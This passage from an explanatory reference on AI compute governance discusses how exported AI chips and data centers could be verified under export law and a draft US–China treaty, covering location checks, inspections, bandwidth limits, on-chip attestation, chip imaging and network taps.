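The second limit arises because a smuggler has no reason to install the program, and a chip without it never appears on the dashboard, so nobody sees that it is missing. To find smuggled chips, officials would need a list of every chip sold and a rule that each must reply at set intervals, so that a missing reply would count as a warning. IAPS likewise recommends combining location checks with a central register of chips.

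### How the methods compare

Jacob Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen of CSET compared five ways to locate exported chips in their 2026 report, *Tracking AI Chips*: in-person inspection, video inspection, inspection by mail, inventory software and geolocation. Geolocation includes GPS, response-time checks and estimates based on the networks a chip connects to. They asked whether each method was verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Feldgoise told Tavenner that only physical inspections and response-time checks currently meet all four criteria. The others are not secure enough, and some are also inaccurate or hard to verify.

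Judging by Nvidia's description, Fleet Intelligence looks most like inventory software, a category that CSET considers too insecure to rely on. Nvidia could probably fix this by adding response-time checks from landmarks that the chips' owner does not control, since its newer chips can already sign messages.

CSET also compared costs in more than 10 million simulated scenarios, and physical inspections never found more diverted chips per dollar than response-time checks. The likely reason is that a server can repeat a check thousands of times for almost nothing, while every visit takes an official's time and often a flight. The simulations can't show how often a determined state would manage to copy the keys, and a cheap way to copy them would make response-time checks nearly worthless. Feldgoise himself says the checks have serious limitations. He expects them to generate leads and make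 smuggling more expensive, but says nobody can know how much smuggling they would deter.

Many of the leads will be false. Suppose a register lists a million chips, smugglers have taken 1,000 of them, and 1% of the rest fail to reply in a given week because they are in storage, under repair or cut off by a network fault. About 11,000 chips would then be silent, and only one in eleven of those would be smuggled. Officials could not visit every silent chip, but they might not need to, because AI chips usually come in servers of eight or more and smugglers tend to move whole servers. An official could sort the list by owner and begin with a site where several hundred chips fell silent on the same day.

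### The Chip Security Act

Lawmakers introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025 and said that the technology for it already existed. The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed it in March 2026. The Senate then put a companion version into its annual defense bill, according to Mondaq's *Navigating GPU Export Controls And AI Use Restrictions In Data Center Operations* (2026). Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* reported, citing unnamed sources, that Senator Tim Scott, the last lawmaker whose consent was needed, agreed on December 3 to including the act in the final defense package. Congress, which has passed a defense bill every year for half a century, still had to pass the package before the act could become law.

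The House committee's version gives the Commerce Department up to a year after enactment to require a "chip security mechanism" on covered chips that companies export, re-export or transfer within a foreign country. The mechanism must make it possible to reliably verify whether someone has illegally diverted the chip. It can be software, firmware, hardware or a physical measure, and periodic audits at the customer's site would count. The bill does not require anything that could disable a chip. CAIS Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, which argues for the bill, quotes a clause saying that the bill should not be read as requiring kill switches or geofencing, which would stop a chip from working outside an approved area.

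Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, objects to the word "periodic" because an owner who knows the date of an audit can bring the chips back for it. She wants random visits or very short notice, as in nuclear inspections. Rehman says she has no legal experience, but this argument doesn't require any. The Commerce Department could presumably require surprise visits in its rules even if the law does not.

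In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsored the bill, says Nvidia's representatives privately told him "yeah, of course we can do this" in technical discussions. Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarizes his interview with MIT Technology Review, adds that Nvidia put nothing in writing and did not respond to requests for comment.

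Neither Foster nor the association is neutral, because Foster wants the bill to pass and the association's members would have to pay for compliance. The association's claim looks weak when applied to the bill as a whole, because a company might be able to comply through site audits alone, which BIS has done for years. The claim is more plausible for a remote check that a hostile government could not defeat. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes a demonstration of the basic method on H100s, but nobody has shown that the keys would stay secret if a state that wanted to copy them held the chips for years.

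The freedom to choose a mechanism makes the bill easier both to comply with and to evade. Eastland reports that the bill would accept either location tracking or inventory monitoring, as long as the mechanism can prevent diversion. A company could propose inventory software like the kind CSET rejected, and the Commerce Department would have to decide whether it was good enough. That decision would call for a chip security researcher rather than the licensing engineers BIS hopes to hire. Foster already plans a stricter bill that would require a license to operate advanced GPUs.

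### Who would build it and who would run it

The sources contain little about staffing, but the procedure suggests a fairly clear division of labor. Protecting the private key requires rare experts. They must store it where an owner with a laboratory and plenty of time cannot read it, and write firmware that nobody can replace undetected. Most of them probably work for chip companies, so a treaty body would need a few of its own to attack the design before it trusted the chips' replies. A former Intel firmware engineer interviewed for AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* thought a firmware update would be enough to add location checks to chips. If so, a small team could do the work once for a whole generation of chips.

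Network engineers could set up the landmarks. They would rent server space near the data centers, measure the delay to machines at known locations, and repeat the measurements when internet routes change. They would also need to keep the landmarks out of the prover's control, since anyone who can alter a server's clock can alter the measured distance. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a separate document with the same title as the IAPS paper, draws on interviews with seven professors, which suggests that people at universities as well as chip companies understand the problem.

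IAPS estimates that a software-only system for locating chips would cost less than $1 million to set up and maintain for several years. That would pay for a modest number of servers and a few years of engineers' time, but not for new security hardware in the chips or for site visits.

Ordinary officials could handle most of the daily work. They would read a list of chips that had stopped replying, ask the owners why, and visit a site if the answer was unconvincing. They would also need to regularly visit any data center with no internet connection. Some alerts should go straight to a specialist. If replies from one site slow down by 3 milliseconds overnight, a network engineer can check whether a cable has failed or someone has moved the chips. If two machines reply with the same key at the same time, someone has copied the key, and a chip security expert has to find out how many other keys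 are no longer safe.

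## Inspecting a declared data center: the inspectors in a draft treaty

When a site's chips stop responding to location checks, someone has to inspect the site in person. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues specifies what inspectors could do. It limits unmonitored clusters to 16 H100s, so three ordinary eight-chip servers in one building are enough to bring in inspectors. Owners of larger clusters may keep their chips but must house them at sites that their government has declared to the Coalition Technical Body, the agency that would coordinate the inspections.

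Each government would have 120 days to hand over a register of these chips, with their locations, types, connections and, where available, serial numbers, and would then update it at least every 90 days. It would give 14 days' notice before moving any chips, and inspectors could watch the move. A broken chip would count as working until the agency certified its destruction, so an owner could not explain missing chips by saying they had burned out.

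Inspectors would have continuous access to the declared sites. The draft's methods include in-person inspections, tamper-proof cameras, measurements of power, heat and network traffic, and chip features that would let the treaty's Executive Council disable chips remotely. (The version on the website of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies, a 2025 book about the danger of superintelligence, leaves out remote disabling.) If the agency still could not tell whether chips complied with the rules, the owner would have to switch them off, and inspectors would have to confirm that they stayed off.

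### Counting a hall of 100,000 chips

A hall with 100,000 H100s has 12,500 servers of eight chips each. Suppose the owner has tampered with 125 of the servers (1%), either removing them or putting cheaper chips inside the original cases. Scher and Thiergart would have inspectors check a random sample of the declared chips.

The order of the work matters. A team needs days to get through such a hall, and in that time the owner's staff could carry genuine servers ahead of it from one end to the other. Scher and colleagues want people at the largest data centers on the treaty's first day, before anyone has counted anything, to stop owners from taking chips out. A sensible team would then proceed roughly like this:

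1. Post people at the exits and put up temporary cameras along the aisles.
2. Compare the declared floor plan with the building, count the racks and scan the label on every server.
3. Draw servers at random, have the owner's technicians switch off and open each one, photograph the eight chips and compare their serial numbers with the register.
4. Put a numbered seal on each server after closing it, so that nobody can present the same machine twice.

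The team can easily find missing servers with a full count, so it has to open machines only when checking for swapped ones. The earlier sampling formula gives the number to open.

The figures in the table rest on assumptions made for this example, not on measurements. A pair of inspectors is assumed to scan a label in 30 seconds, take 45 minutes to have a server opened, checked and sealed, and work six productive hours a day. Six pairs share the work.

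| Goal | Servers to open | Working days, including the full count |
|---|---|---|
| 95% chance of finding a false server if 1% are false | 299 | 9 |
| 99% chance if 1% are false | 459 | 12 |
| 95% chance if 0.32% are false | 930 | 22 |

The last row fits the draft treaty, because 320 chips could reach its training limit. If each opening took 90 minutes instead of 45, the shortest inspection would last 15 days instead of 9. Opening a liquid-cooled machine could easily take 90 minutes, because technicians have to disconnect it from the coolant first.

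If each of the 299 servers were out of use for two hours, the owner would lose about 4,800 chip-hours, or 0.2% of what the hall supplies in a day.

An owner who took single chips instead of whole servers would be easier to catch. Removing one chip from each of 1,000 servers would leave 8% of the servers incomplete, and inspectors who opened 36 servers would have a 95% chance of finding an incomplete one.

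### Staying on after the count

Like an export check, a count holds only for the day of the visit, and a hall this size can do a lot of computing in a day. By Scher and colleagues' figures, 100,000 H100s could perform 10^24 FLOP in less than three hours. Annual visits would not be enough to catch a run that short, so the draft treaty calls for permanent monitoring.

Much of the equipment inspectors would need already exists. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons, runs more than 1,400 surveillance cameras and 400 radiation and other sensors, and has more than 23,000 seals in place at nuclear facilities. Scher and Thiergart would probably have inspectors install their own cameras in a data center. The cameras would point at the chips to catch anyone who removes, adds or alters one.

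A seal shows that someone has opened a machine but doesn't prevent it. That works well on a drum of uranium, which nobody needs to open, but servers break down. If 1% of the servers needed a repair each month (again an assumption), technicians would open about four a day. Each time, an inspector would have to watch them break the seal, then record the old and new serial numbers, attach a new seal, and lock up the dead chip until the agency could certify its destruction. This work isn't difficult, but it would require an inspector on site every day.

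Governments have agreed to postings like this before. *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, by Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, describes one under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987. Thirty American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk for 13 years and watched every truck that left the gate. Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah. The inspectors could weigh any vehicle large enough to carry a banned missile, and in some cases X-ray it, but could not go inside the factory. Weighing vehicles presumably took little knowledge of missiles, though someone had to know what a disguised one might look like.

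Votkinsk also suggests how many inspectors would be needed. Staffing one post around the clock takes about five people, allowing for weekends and leave, so 30 people could staff about six posts. That would probably be enough for the exits and camera room of a large data center. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has only two resident inspectors at each commercial power plant, but it supervises domestic companies, not a rival state.

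Monitoring a data center would be harder in one respect than monitoring the missile plant at Votkinsk, because an AI chip fits in a backpack while a missile needs a truck. The guards would have to X-ray bags and search people as well as vehicles. They would also depend more on the cameras and seals inside, which the inspectors at Votkinsk did not have.

Switched-off machines are the simplest to watch. The owner's electricians unplug them, inspectors seal the circuit breakers, and a meter on the hall's supply shows whether anything is running. One H100 draws about 700 watts, so the chips in the full hall draw 70 megawatts. If 320 of them were secretly running, they would add 224 kilowatts, which would be obvious in a hall that was shut down but not in a busy one. Scher and Thiergart would reserve shutdowns for emergencies and periods of transition, because AI systems may be supporting critical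 services.

### Limiting the traffic between groups of chips

Since inspectors cannot see what busy chips are doing, Scher and Thiergart suggest wiring the chips so that a large training run would be impractically slow. The chips would sit in groups of 128, or 16 servers. Chips within a group could exchange data at full speed, for example 400 gigabits per second. Links between groups would carry only 1 megabit per second, which is slower than most home internet connections.

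The limit relies on training needing much more traffic than inference, as described earlier. Scher and Thiergart base their estimate on Llama 3.1 405B, a 405-billion-parameter model that Meta released in 2024. Groups that train it together must exchange an update for every parameter after each batch of training data. At two bytes per parameter, that comes to about 810 gigabytes every 6.2 seconds. A group that runs the finished model only needs to receive and send text.

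| What a group of 128 chips is doing | Data exchanged with the outside, per second in one direction |
|---|---|
| Training with other groups in the usual way | 131 gigabytes |
| Training with methods adapted to slow connections | 13.1 megabytes |
| *Suggested limit (1 megabit)* | *125 kilobytes* |
| Reading text during inference | 85 kilobytes |
| Writing text during inference | 17 kilobytes |

Researchers can train models over slow connections by compressing the updates and exchanging them less often. Scher and Thiergart assume that each method reduces the communication needed by a factor of 100. They then set the limit about 100 times lower than that, so that a three-month training run would take about 25 years. They stress that the figure is only an illustration and that a real limit would need advice from AI developers.

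But at 1 megabit per second, loading the model onto the chips would take 75 days. Scher and Thiergart would therefore allow a burst of full speed, perhaps once every 48 hours. A cheat could use the bursts to merge the groups' updates. At the pace of Llama's training, a group would complete about 28,000 steps between bursts, while in the experiments that Scher and Thiergart cite, groups merged their work after 500 steps or fewer. Training may not work with gaps that long, but an engineer would have to follow the research to be sure. Allowing full speed only for incoming data would help, because the groups could not then use the bursts to send their updates out.

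Network engineers would probably check the wiring much as they check any new network. They would take the owner's diagram, pick cables at random and follow each one from port to port, looking for a link that bypasses the limit. They would copy the settings from the switches, which direct traffic between machines, and compare them with the approved version. Then they would send test data from one group to another and time the transfer. If each of the hall's 781 groups took an engineer 20 minutes, five engineers would need about nine working days, as long as the shortest inspection in the earlier table.

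A software setting can be changed a minute after the engineers leave, so Scher and Thiergart prefer special equipment with a physical switch between slow and fast modes, which a camera can watch. An ordinary Ethernet cable typically carries at least 1 gigabit per second, which is too fast for the slow mode. They would also monitor the equipment's makers, in case some of it is faster than it should be. They suggest enclosing each group in a metal cage that blocks radio signals, because a hidden transmitter as fast as a 5G phone could carry enough data for distributed training.

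These limits suit treaties with higher thresholds better than the draft treaty, whose thresholds are so low that a single group of 128 chips could exceed them on its own. The group would reach 10^24 FLOP in 91 days on Scher and colleagues' assumptions about chip speed, or in 226 days on the more cautious assumptions used earlier in this reference. In 9 to 23 days, it would pass the separate limit of 10^23 FLOP for further training of older models.

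Groups of 16 chips would need eight times as long as groups of 128. They can run Llama 3.1 405B, but less efficiently than larger groups, which would raise the owner's costs. If the ban were set at 10^25 FLOP, a group of 128 would need at least two and a half years to reach it, and the method looks much more convincing.

The bandwidth limit would also have to change if training changed. Scher and Thiergart warn that developers may come to spend most of a training run's computing on generating data for the model to learn from, which is inference and would not be slowed by the limit. The limit could also hinder permitted work, because models that produce images or video may need more bandwidth than it allows.

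### Could inspectors start tomorrow?

Scher and Thiergart's claim that inspections could start at once is nearly right for counting chips. They estimate less than a year for checking chips' identity and number, and less than two years for joint monitoring of the gates. They also claim that access can often substitute for unfinished technology, and their best example is the bandwidth limit, which requires modified network equipment and people in the building but no new chips or inspection of the owner's code.

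Inspectors learn less about the workload from access to the hall, because they cannot see what the chips are computing. For training runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, which the draft permits under supervision, the owner must therefore also show the agency all the training code and data. Inspectors representing the United States and China must confirm on site that the code uses only methods from an approved list, and must agree in writing before the run starts. They may not take any data away.

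Inspecting code is much harder than counting. The inspectors have to recognize a forbidden technique in code they have never seen, which may have been written to mislead them. Even if they understood the code perfectly, that would not prove that the chips later ran it. To check that, a verifier needs records from the chips or the network, or has to repeat part of the computation.

An inspector who opens a server also can't see whether the silicon has been altered, because only heat sinks and labels are visible. In their discussion of factories, Scher and colleagues concede that it is difficult to tell from the outside what a chip can do. A state that controls a chipmaker could put a different processor under the same cover, or add a circuit that makes the chip report false information about itself. Scher and Thiergart take such backdoors seriously because they expect states might spend billions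 of dollars on evasion.

To find an alteration, a laboratory would have to strip the chip down and compare its circuits with a trusted design under a microscope. This destroys the chip and takes skilled people a long time, so an inspectorate could examine only a few chips this way. Testing ten would give about a 10% chance of finding an alteration that affected 1% of the chips in the hall.

Access is a partial substitute here, though, because inspectors can rely on their own cameras, seals, meters and cables instead of the chip's reports. A backdoor in the chip is then a much smaller threat than it would be to a remote system that relies on the chip's signature. The inspectors would still miss a chip that was secretly faster than its label.

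### Three inspections or seven

Governments may refuse this much access even when they want the treaty. According to a War on the Rocks article on AI verification, in early 1963 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev offered three on-site inspections a year to verify a ban on all nuclear tests, and the United States asked for seven. Seismographs could not always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake, so inspectors would have had to visit the site, which would also have let a foreign government look around.

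The two governments were arguing about how much doubt and how much spying they could tolerate, and neither number came from a technical calculation. If 50 tremors a year had looked suspicious and one had been a bomb, three random inspections would have had a 6% chance of finding it, and seven would have had a 14% chance. The governments did not agree on a full ban, and the treaty they signed later that year left out underground tests, the kind that required inspections.

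An honest inspector in a data center would learn much that has nothing to do with compliance. War on the Rocks mentions how quickly a state can mobilize its computing power, where the bottlenecks are, which sites do national-security work and how a leading laboratory organizes its training. The inspector may also work for the rival government. In the arms control agreements that Andersson Sundén and colleagues studied, bilateral treaties relied on the parties' own inspectors 95% of the time.

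The proposals include some protection against this. The draft treaty allows more automated monitoring and less access for foreigners at sensitive sites, but these are the sites a rival would most want to see. Scher and Thiergart suggest that inspectors who read code might have to live at the site for a time with restricted communication with their home country. They think the secrets could be out of date within months or a couple of years. A long stay under these conditions would put off many of the engineers the inspectorate needs.

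The draft allows up to 20 challenge inspections a year in each country for suspected sites that nobody has declared. Both the host and the accuser must approve the inspectors. The host has 24 hours to let them in, and meanwhile officials can watch the site and search anyone who leaves. In that time the host could delete the records of a training run, but it could not get thousands of servers past a guarded gate.

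The greater weakness is that the Executive Council has to approve each challenge inspection by consensus. At first its only members are the United States and China, so either could block an inspection on its own territory. Andersson Sundén and colleagues argue that states have historically not invoked challenge inspections against violators backed by a great power, and propose that anomalies in the computing data trigger an inspection automatically. That would avoid the veto, but someone would have to decide beforehand what counts as an anomaly.

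### Who could do each step

Judging by the procedures, most of the people at the site could be ordinary officials and technicians.

| Step | Main equipment | Who could do it | What they would pass on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check the declaration, count and scan servers | Register, floor plan, barcode scanner | Ordinary official | Labels that do not match the register |
| Open servers and read chip numbers | Hand tools, camera, reference photographs | Server technician, with an official to keep the record | Chips that look unfamiliar |
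| Look after seals and cameras | Numbered seals, sealed cameras, secure storage for images | Ordinary official, after a technician has installed them | A damaged seal or a gap in the recording |
| Watch the exits | X-ray machine, scales, log of deliveries | Ordinary official, such as a customs officer | Parts nobody can identify |
| Confirm that machines are off | Power meter, thermal camera | Electrician | Power use that nobody can explain |
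| Check bandwidth limits | Cable tester, laptop, speed-limiting equipment | Network engineer | Traffic that might be a new training method |
| Approve training code | Secure computer at the site | Rare expert with experience of large training runs | Disputes, to the agency and the two governments |
| Look for altered silicon | Electron microscope, trusted reference chips | Rare expert in a laboratory | Suspected tampering, to the Executive Council |

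The design work needs more expertise than the table shows. Someone has to invent a seal that a state laboratory cannot open and reseal without leaving a trace, and an expert in distributed training has to set the bandwidth limit and revise it as methods improve. But a few people could do this work for every site.

For the example hall, six pairs of inspectors, five network engineers, a leader and two interpreters would make a team of 20. The team might not include any rare experts, as long as it could send photographs, network switch settings and a few suspect chips to people elsewhere. But under the draft, the inspectors who approve a supervised training run have to be in the building, so rare experts from both the United States and China would have to travel to the site for each such run.

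## Workload attestation by the chip itself: Nvidia's Confidential Computing

Inspectors who have approved a training program still need evidence that the chips ran that program and not another. The most direct evidence would come from the chips themselves. Recent Nvidia chips can already produce an attestation, a signed statement of the chip's identity and the software it started with. Attestation is part of Confidential Computing, a feature Nvidia introduced with the H100 generation.

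Confidential Computing is meant for customers who rent chips from a cloud company and want to keep their data secret from it. They also want proof that the company hasn't tampered with the machine. Under a treaty, the inspected party would own the chips and would often run the workload too.

### From a key in the silicon to a signed report

Nvidia has published little about how the feature works inside the chip. Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025), in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, reconstructed much of it on an H100 by intercepting the messages between the chip and Nvidia's software. An attestation takes six steps:

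1. **Key.** During manufacture, the chipmaker burns a unique secret key into the silicon, and Nvidia signs a certificate for the matching public key.
2. **Secure boot.** When the chip starts, a small program that nobody can change checks Nvidia's signature on the next piece of firmware before running it. That piece checks the one after it, and so on. Altered firmware fails the check and does not run.
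3. **Measurement.** The chip computes a hash, a short digital fingerprint, of each piece of firmware and of its settings. Any change to the firmware changes the hash.
4. **Signature.** The chip combines its secret key with some of these measurements to make another key, and uses that to sign a report containing 64 measurement records.
5. **Certificate check.** The verifier's software follows a chain of five certificates from the chip back to Nvidia's root certificate. It also asks an Nvidia server whether the company has revoked any of them.
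6. **Comparison.** The software downloads Nvidia's list of expected measurements and compares it with the report. A mismatch means that the chip is not in the state it should be in.

The last two steps are routine. An ordinary computer can check thousands of signatures a second, so it could check a hall of 100,000 chips in minutes. An official could run the program and print a list of failures, and a system administrator could explain most of them, such as those caused by an outdated driver.

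Passing attestation means that a key certified by Nvidia signed a report listing firmware that Nvidia approves. How useful this is for verifying a treaty depends on what the report covers and whether anyone else could have used the key.

### What a treaty would need besides

Nvidia's report covers the GPU's firmware and settings, and the server's main processor produces a second report on the software loaded at launch. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes a system in which the verifier checks both reports, and the GPU releases its encryption keys only if they pass. A treaty body could therefore require that the software measured at launch include the approved training program.

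A program can load more code, another model or different data an hour after launch without changing the launch report. Confidential Computing also hides this later activity by encrypting the model, the data and the results whenever they leave the chip. Cloud customers want that secrecy, but it works against an inspector. It could even interfere with network taps, because the traffic they record would be unreadable unless the prover handed over the keys.

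The owner can also leave Confidential Computing off. A cloud customer would notice and refuse to send data, but a government that wants to train a model in secret would willingly use a chip that reports nothing. Baker and colleagues would therefore require a form of secure boot that the owner cannot switch off or tamper with unnoticed.

Confidential Computing is also harder to use for large training runs on older chips. Gu and colleagues had eight H100s but could test only one at a time, because their system did not support Confidential Computing across several GPUs. *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) notes that the H100 encrypts neither its own memory nor its direct links to other H100s, so protected traffic has to go through the server instead. The newer Blackwell chips encrypt both, but as of September 2025 no cloud company offered the Blackwell B100 with Confidential Computing.

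The largest missing piece is a trustworthy log of what ran after launch. Baker and colleagues propose that the chips' system software sign a certificate for every workload. The certificate could state, for example, that a particular model was produced from particular code and data. A limited version of these certificates already exists as open-source software. In the full version, the prover would declare whether a workload is training or inference and where in memory the model and data are. The system software would then check the declaration against the code and how the data moves, which differs between training and inference.

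Checking a dishonest declaration is much harder. A cheat could disguise a forbidden model's parameters as harmless output, and Baker and colleagues list detecting such tricks as an unsolved problem. Solving it will require experts who understand both large training runs and the software closest to the hardware, and such experts are rare.

The log also has to be complete. Each chip could count its certificates with a stored counter that can only increase. If the count is 412 and the prover hands over 409 certificates, three are missing. Comparing the two numbers takes no technical skill. As in a location check, the chip would sign a new random number along with the count, so that the prover couldn't reuse an old reply. The chips would also have to check that every other chip in the cluster runs the logging software, because a single server without it could send them unrecorded instructions.

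Auditing the logging software would be a large job, but it may be feasible. The Linux operating system has millions of lines of code, and researchers have found more than 1,000 vulnerabilities in it in recent years. But a hypervisor, the program that keeps virtual machines apart, can have only tens of thousands of lines. One security expert told Baker and colleagues that a small open-source hypervisor would be suitable even for high-stakes uses after extensive auditing.

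### Whether to believe the chip

A verifier who accepts a valid signature is also assuming that several other things are true. The last column of this table is inferred from the work involved.

| What has to be true | How it could fail | Who could check |
|---|---|---|
| The design has no hidden functions | The designer adds a circuit that falsifies the measurements | Chip designers with access to the full design |
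| The factory built that design | Someone alters the layout, perhaps in only some of the chips | A laboratory that can image the chip's circuits |
| Nobody else has the key | Someone copies it at the factory or extracts it later | Chip security researchers, and inspectors who follow the chip from the factory |
| Only approved firmware has a valid signature | The designer signs a special version for its own government | Software auditors from both sides |

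Nvidia issues both the certificates and the list of expected measurements. If the US government could compel Nvidia to sign firmware that falsifies reports, American chips could pass every check while sending Chinese inspectors false information. The same would be true of Huawei's chips and the Chinese government. Baker and colleagues suggest revoking the chip designer's signing keys and having both sides work out the expected measurements together.

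Gu and colleagues' experience suggests that the design is hard for outsiders to judge. In one experiment, they read all 4.2 million locations in the part of the H100 that exposes the chip's control settings to a server. With Confidential Computing on, 99.78% of the locations returned zero, but 1,042 still returned other values. Public documents explain only a few of the chip's settings, so Gu and colleagues asked Nvidia what the exposed ones do and why they must be readable. The exposed settings may be harmless, but a rival's engineers would have the same trouble finding out.

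Key storage is at least as worrying, because researchers with physical access have defeated commercial versions of these protections, sometimes alone and on small budgets. Nvidia designed its system for an attacker who may control the server and even unplug the GPU, but the company doesn't claim to stop sophisticated attacks on the inside of the chip.

This may be good enough for a cloud company's customers. The company would gain little by stealing their secrets and could lose its business if they found out. A government that owns the chips has much more to gain, can ruin hundreds of them while learning to extract a key, and may have had years to practice. With a copied key, it could fake clean reports on an ordinary computer while the real chip trained a forbidden model.

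Cameras and seals would make such an attack harder after installation. Harack and colleagues also suggest that the verifier send each device a new challenge every few seconds, leaving the owner little time to work on it unnoticed. None of these measures would help if the owner had copied the key before inspectors arrived. Attestation would therefore be more convincing for new chips, which inspectors could follow from the factory, than for the millions already in use.

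Engineers can fix some firmware flaws with an update, but they usually cannot fix a flaw in the silicon. Baker and colleagues estimate that replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. At that price, replacing the 20.2 million chips in Epoch AI's ledger would cost about $600 billion.

### Taking a sample of chips apart

Baker and colleagues propose that a laboratory take apart a random sample of chips to check that the factory built the declared design. Technicians would remove the circuit layers one by one and photograph each with a scanning electron microscope. Software would compare the images with the layout in the design files, then trace the circuits to confirm that the layout performs the functions specified in the design.

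The laboratory would need equipment for preparing samples and removing layers, electron microscopes, and computers to assemble and match the images. The chip industry already uses these methods to diagnose chip failures and gather evidence for intellectual property lawsuits, so chipmakers and firms that work on such lawsuits presumably have the laboratories and technicians. Baker and colleagues name no laboratory that could handle a complete AI chip, and they list matching a scanned layout to a design as an unsolved research problem.

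One reason is size, since an H100's silicon covers about 814 square millimeters. Assuming pixels 5 nanometers wide and a microscope that records 20 million pixels a second, imaging one layer would take almost 19 days. Modern chips can have up to 100 layers, so at that rate a single microscope could need about five years for one chip. The upper layers have larger features and would go faster, but the whole chip would still take far too long.

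Baker and colleagues therefore suggest scanning only the parts that matter, such as a dedicated security processor. If that part covered one square millimeter, the same microscope could image all 100 layers in a little over two days. By the sampling formula used earlier, scanning 299 chips gives a 95% chance of finding an alteration present in 1% of all the chips. Ten microscopes could scan that many in about ten weeks, not counting preparation. The destroyed chips would cost about $9 million, or 0.3% of the $3 billion price of 100,000 chips. But this approach would miss anything outside the scanned part, including a circuit that bypasses the security processor.

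Another proposal is to take 100 copies of a chip and examine a different layer in each, so that the microscopes can work on all the layers at once. This works well if the designer put the same backdoor in every chip, but badly if only 1% of the chips contain an alteration and it shows in only one layer. The laboratory would then need about 30,000 chips for a 95% chance of finding it, compared with 299 if it examined every layer of each chip.

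A perfect match would show only that the chip follows the design files. Experts would still have to search the design for hidden functions, and its owner would have to let them see it. Harack and colleagues expect chip designers such as Nvidia, manufacturers such as TSMC and their home governments to resist strongly, because the designs and production methods are among their most valuable secrets.

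Harack and colleagues are also doubtful about imaging, because nobody knows how to prove that two chips are identical. A laboratory could approve dozens of chips and still not be certain about the next one.

A verifier worried about secret training can accept checking only a sample of chips, because one chip that misreports its work cannot train a large model. Sampling offers little protection to the prover, who may worry that a foreign chip contains a backdoor for spies, because a single such chip in the wrong place might expose the secrets of a whole cluster.

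### Smallest errors or least trust

Baker and colleagues think that on-chip methods could eventually have smaller margins of error than any other kind of verification. Software on the chip can examine the code and data directly, while an outside observer has to infer them from traffic or power use, which leaves room for mistakes and tricks.

Harack and colleagues agree that existing Confidential Computing is extremely useful. It is one of their two main routes to verification, provided both sides inspect all the hardware and then monitor it continuously. They object mainly to making a treaty depend on new features inside advanced chips. Nvidia or Huawei might have to help build these features, rivals would find it very hard to confirm that the features had no other purpose, and it would take several years for enough chips to have them.

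Despite their different conclusions, Baker and colleagues and Harack and colleagues both doubt that current chips and the next generation are secure enough. Baker and colleagues found that chipmakers rarely ask leading outside researchers to attack their products, and that Nvidia had no program in 2025 to pay people who report flaws. Harack and colleagues have the stronger case for the next few years, because a small margin of error is no use to a government that does not trust the chip's reports. Those reports would still be worth collecting, since a cheat would have to make them match the records from cameras and power meters.

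### A simpler processor beside the AI chip

Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or FlexHEGs, are meant to provide most of the benefit without requiring trust in the AI chip. James Petrie and colleagues described them in 2024, and Petrie and Onni Aarne published a further version in 2025. Scher and Thiergart describe the general idea as a secure processor that works alongside an AI chip, inside an enclosure that might destroy the chip if it detects tampering. The processor could save snapshots of the AI chip's memory to compare with the declared workload, or control which other chips the AI chip can exchange data with.

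The secure processor needs much less computing power than the AI chip, so a factory could make it with older technology and larger circuits. This would make it much easier to image. Harack and colleagues note that laboratories can reliably image simple chips with large features. Rival states could also design the processor together and watch the factory make it. If either side found a flaw, they could replace the small processor and keep the expensive AI chips.

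Scher and Thiergart estimated in 2024 that engineers could design and test one version in less than two years and then fit it to existing chips. Harack and colleagues think engineers could design, build and install some hardware outside the AI chip in as little as several months of focused work. Both are researchers' estimates rather than manufacturers' schedules, and the shorter one probably applies only to simple devices.

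The difficulty depends on how much data the processor has to monitor. Nvidia puts the AI chip and its memory in one package, and they exchange terabytes of data every second. Baker and colleagues say that recording this traffic, or the traffic on the direct links between chips, would be very difficult, and that the strongest versions of the idea need redesigned hardware around the chip. Recording traffic between servers is easier but reveals less. Baker and colleagues describe the 2025 version of the idea as closely related to network taps, while earlier versions emphasized servers that block forbidden workloads.

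An enclosure that destroys its contents also has to be very reliable. If it held a server with eight H100s, a false alarm would destroy $240,000 worth of chips. With 12,500 such servers and one false alarm per thousand servers a year, the owner would lose about $3 million a year. A large company could tolerate that, but a government might ask whether its rival could set off the alarms on purpose. Chip security researchers from both countries would have to answer that question before anyone installed the enclosures. Technicians could do most of the installation, and officials could inspect the enclosures afterwards much as they would inspect seals.

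## Recording workloads from outside the chip: the Amodo and Lucid test systems

A verifier who doesn't trust the chips can record what passes through the cables around them. A data center's questions and answers have to travel over a network, so a tap on the right cable can record them without help from Nvidia or Huawei. The verifier can later ask to see a few of the records and repeat the calculations behind them, a method called re-execution.

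Amodo and Lucid were both building systems to test recording workloads from outside the chip in 2026, and Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* describes both. Amodo, a hardware engineering firm, was putting network taps on a rack of Nvidia H200s, a version of the H100 with more memory. Its pilot used the DiFR method to compare regenerated answers with the originals. Amodo also had projects on tap design, power analysis and wiping a machine's memory.

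Lucid Computing, a startup, has fitted instruments to racks of H100 servers inside a research cluster. A government-funded red team, which attacks the system to find its weaknesses, has technical authority over the test plan and publishes the results, including negative ones. This makes the tests more credible, because a company that plans its own tests can leave out attacks it expects to succeed. Amodo does not say which government funds the team.

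In its *AI Infrastructure Field Guide*, Lucid Computing also offers qualified outside researchers free use of a cage in a commercial data center in Sunnyvale, California, if they commit to publishing the outcome. The cage had one cabinet and no guaranteed GPUs, so it would suit tests of cabling, power and access better than tests of re-execution.

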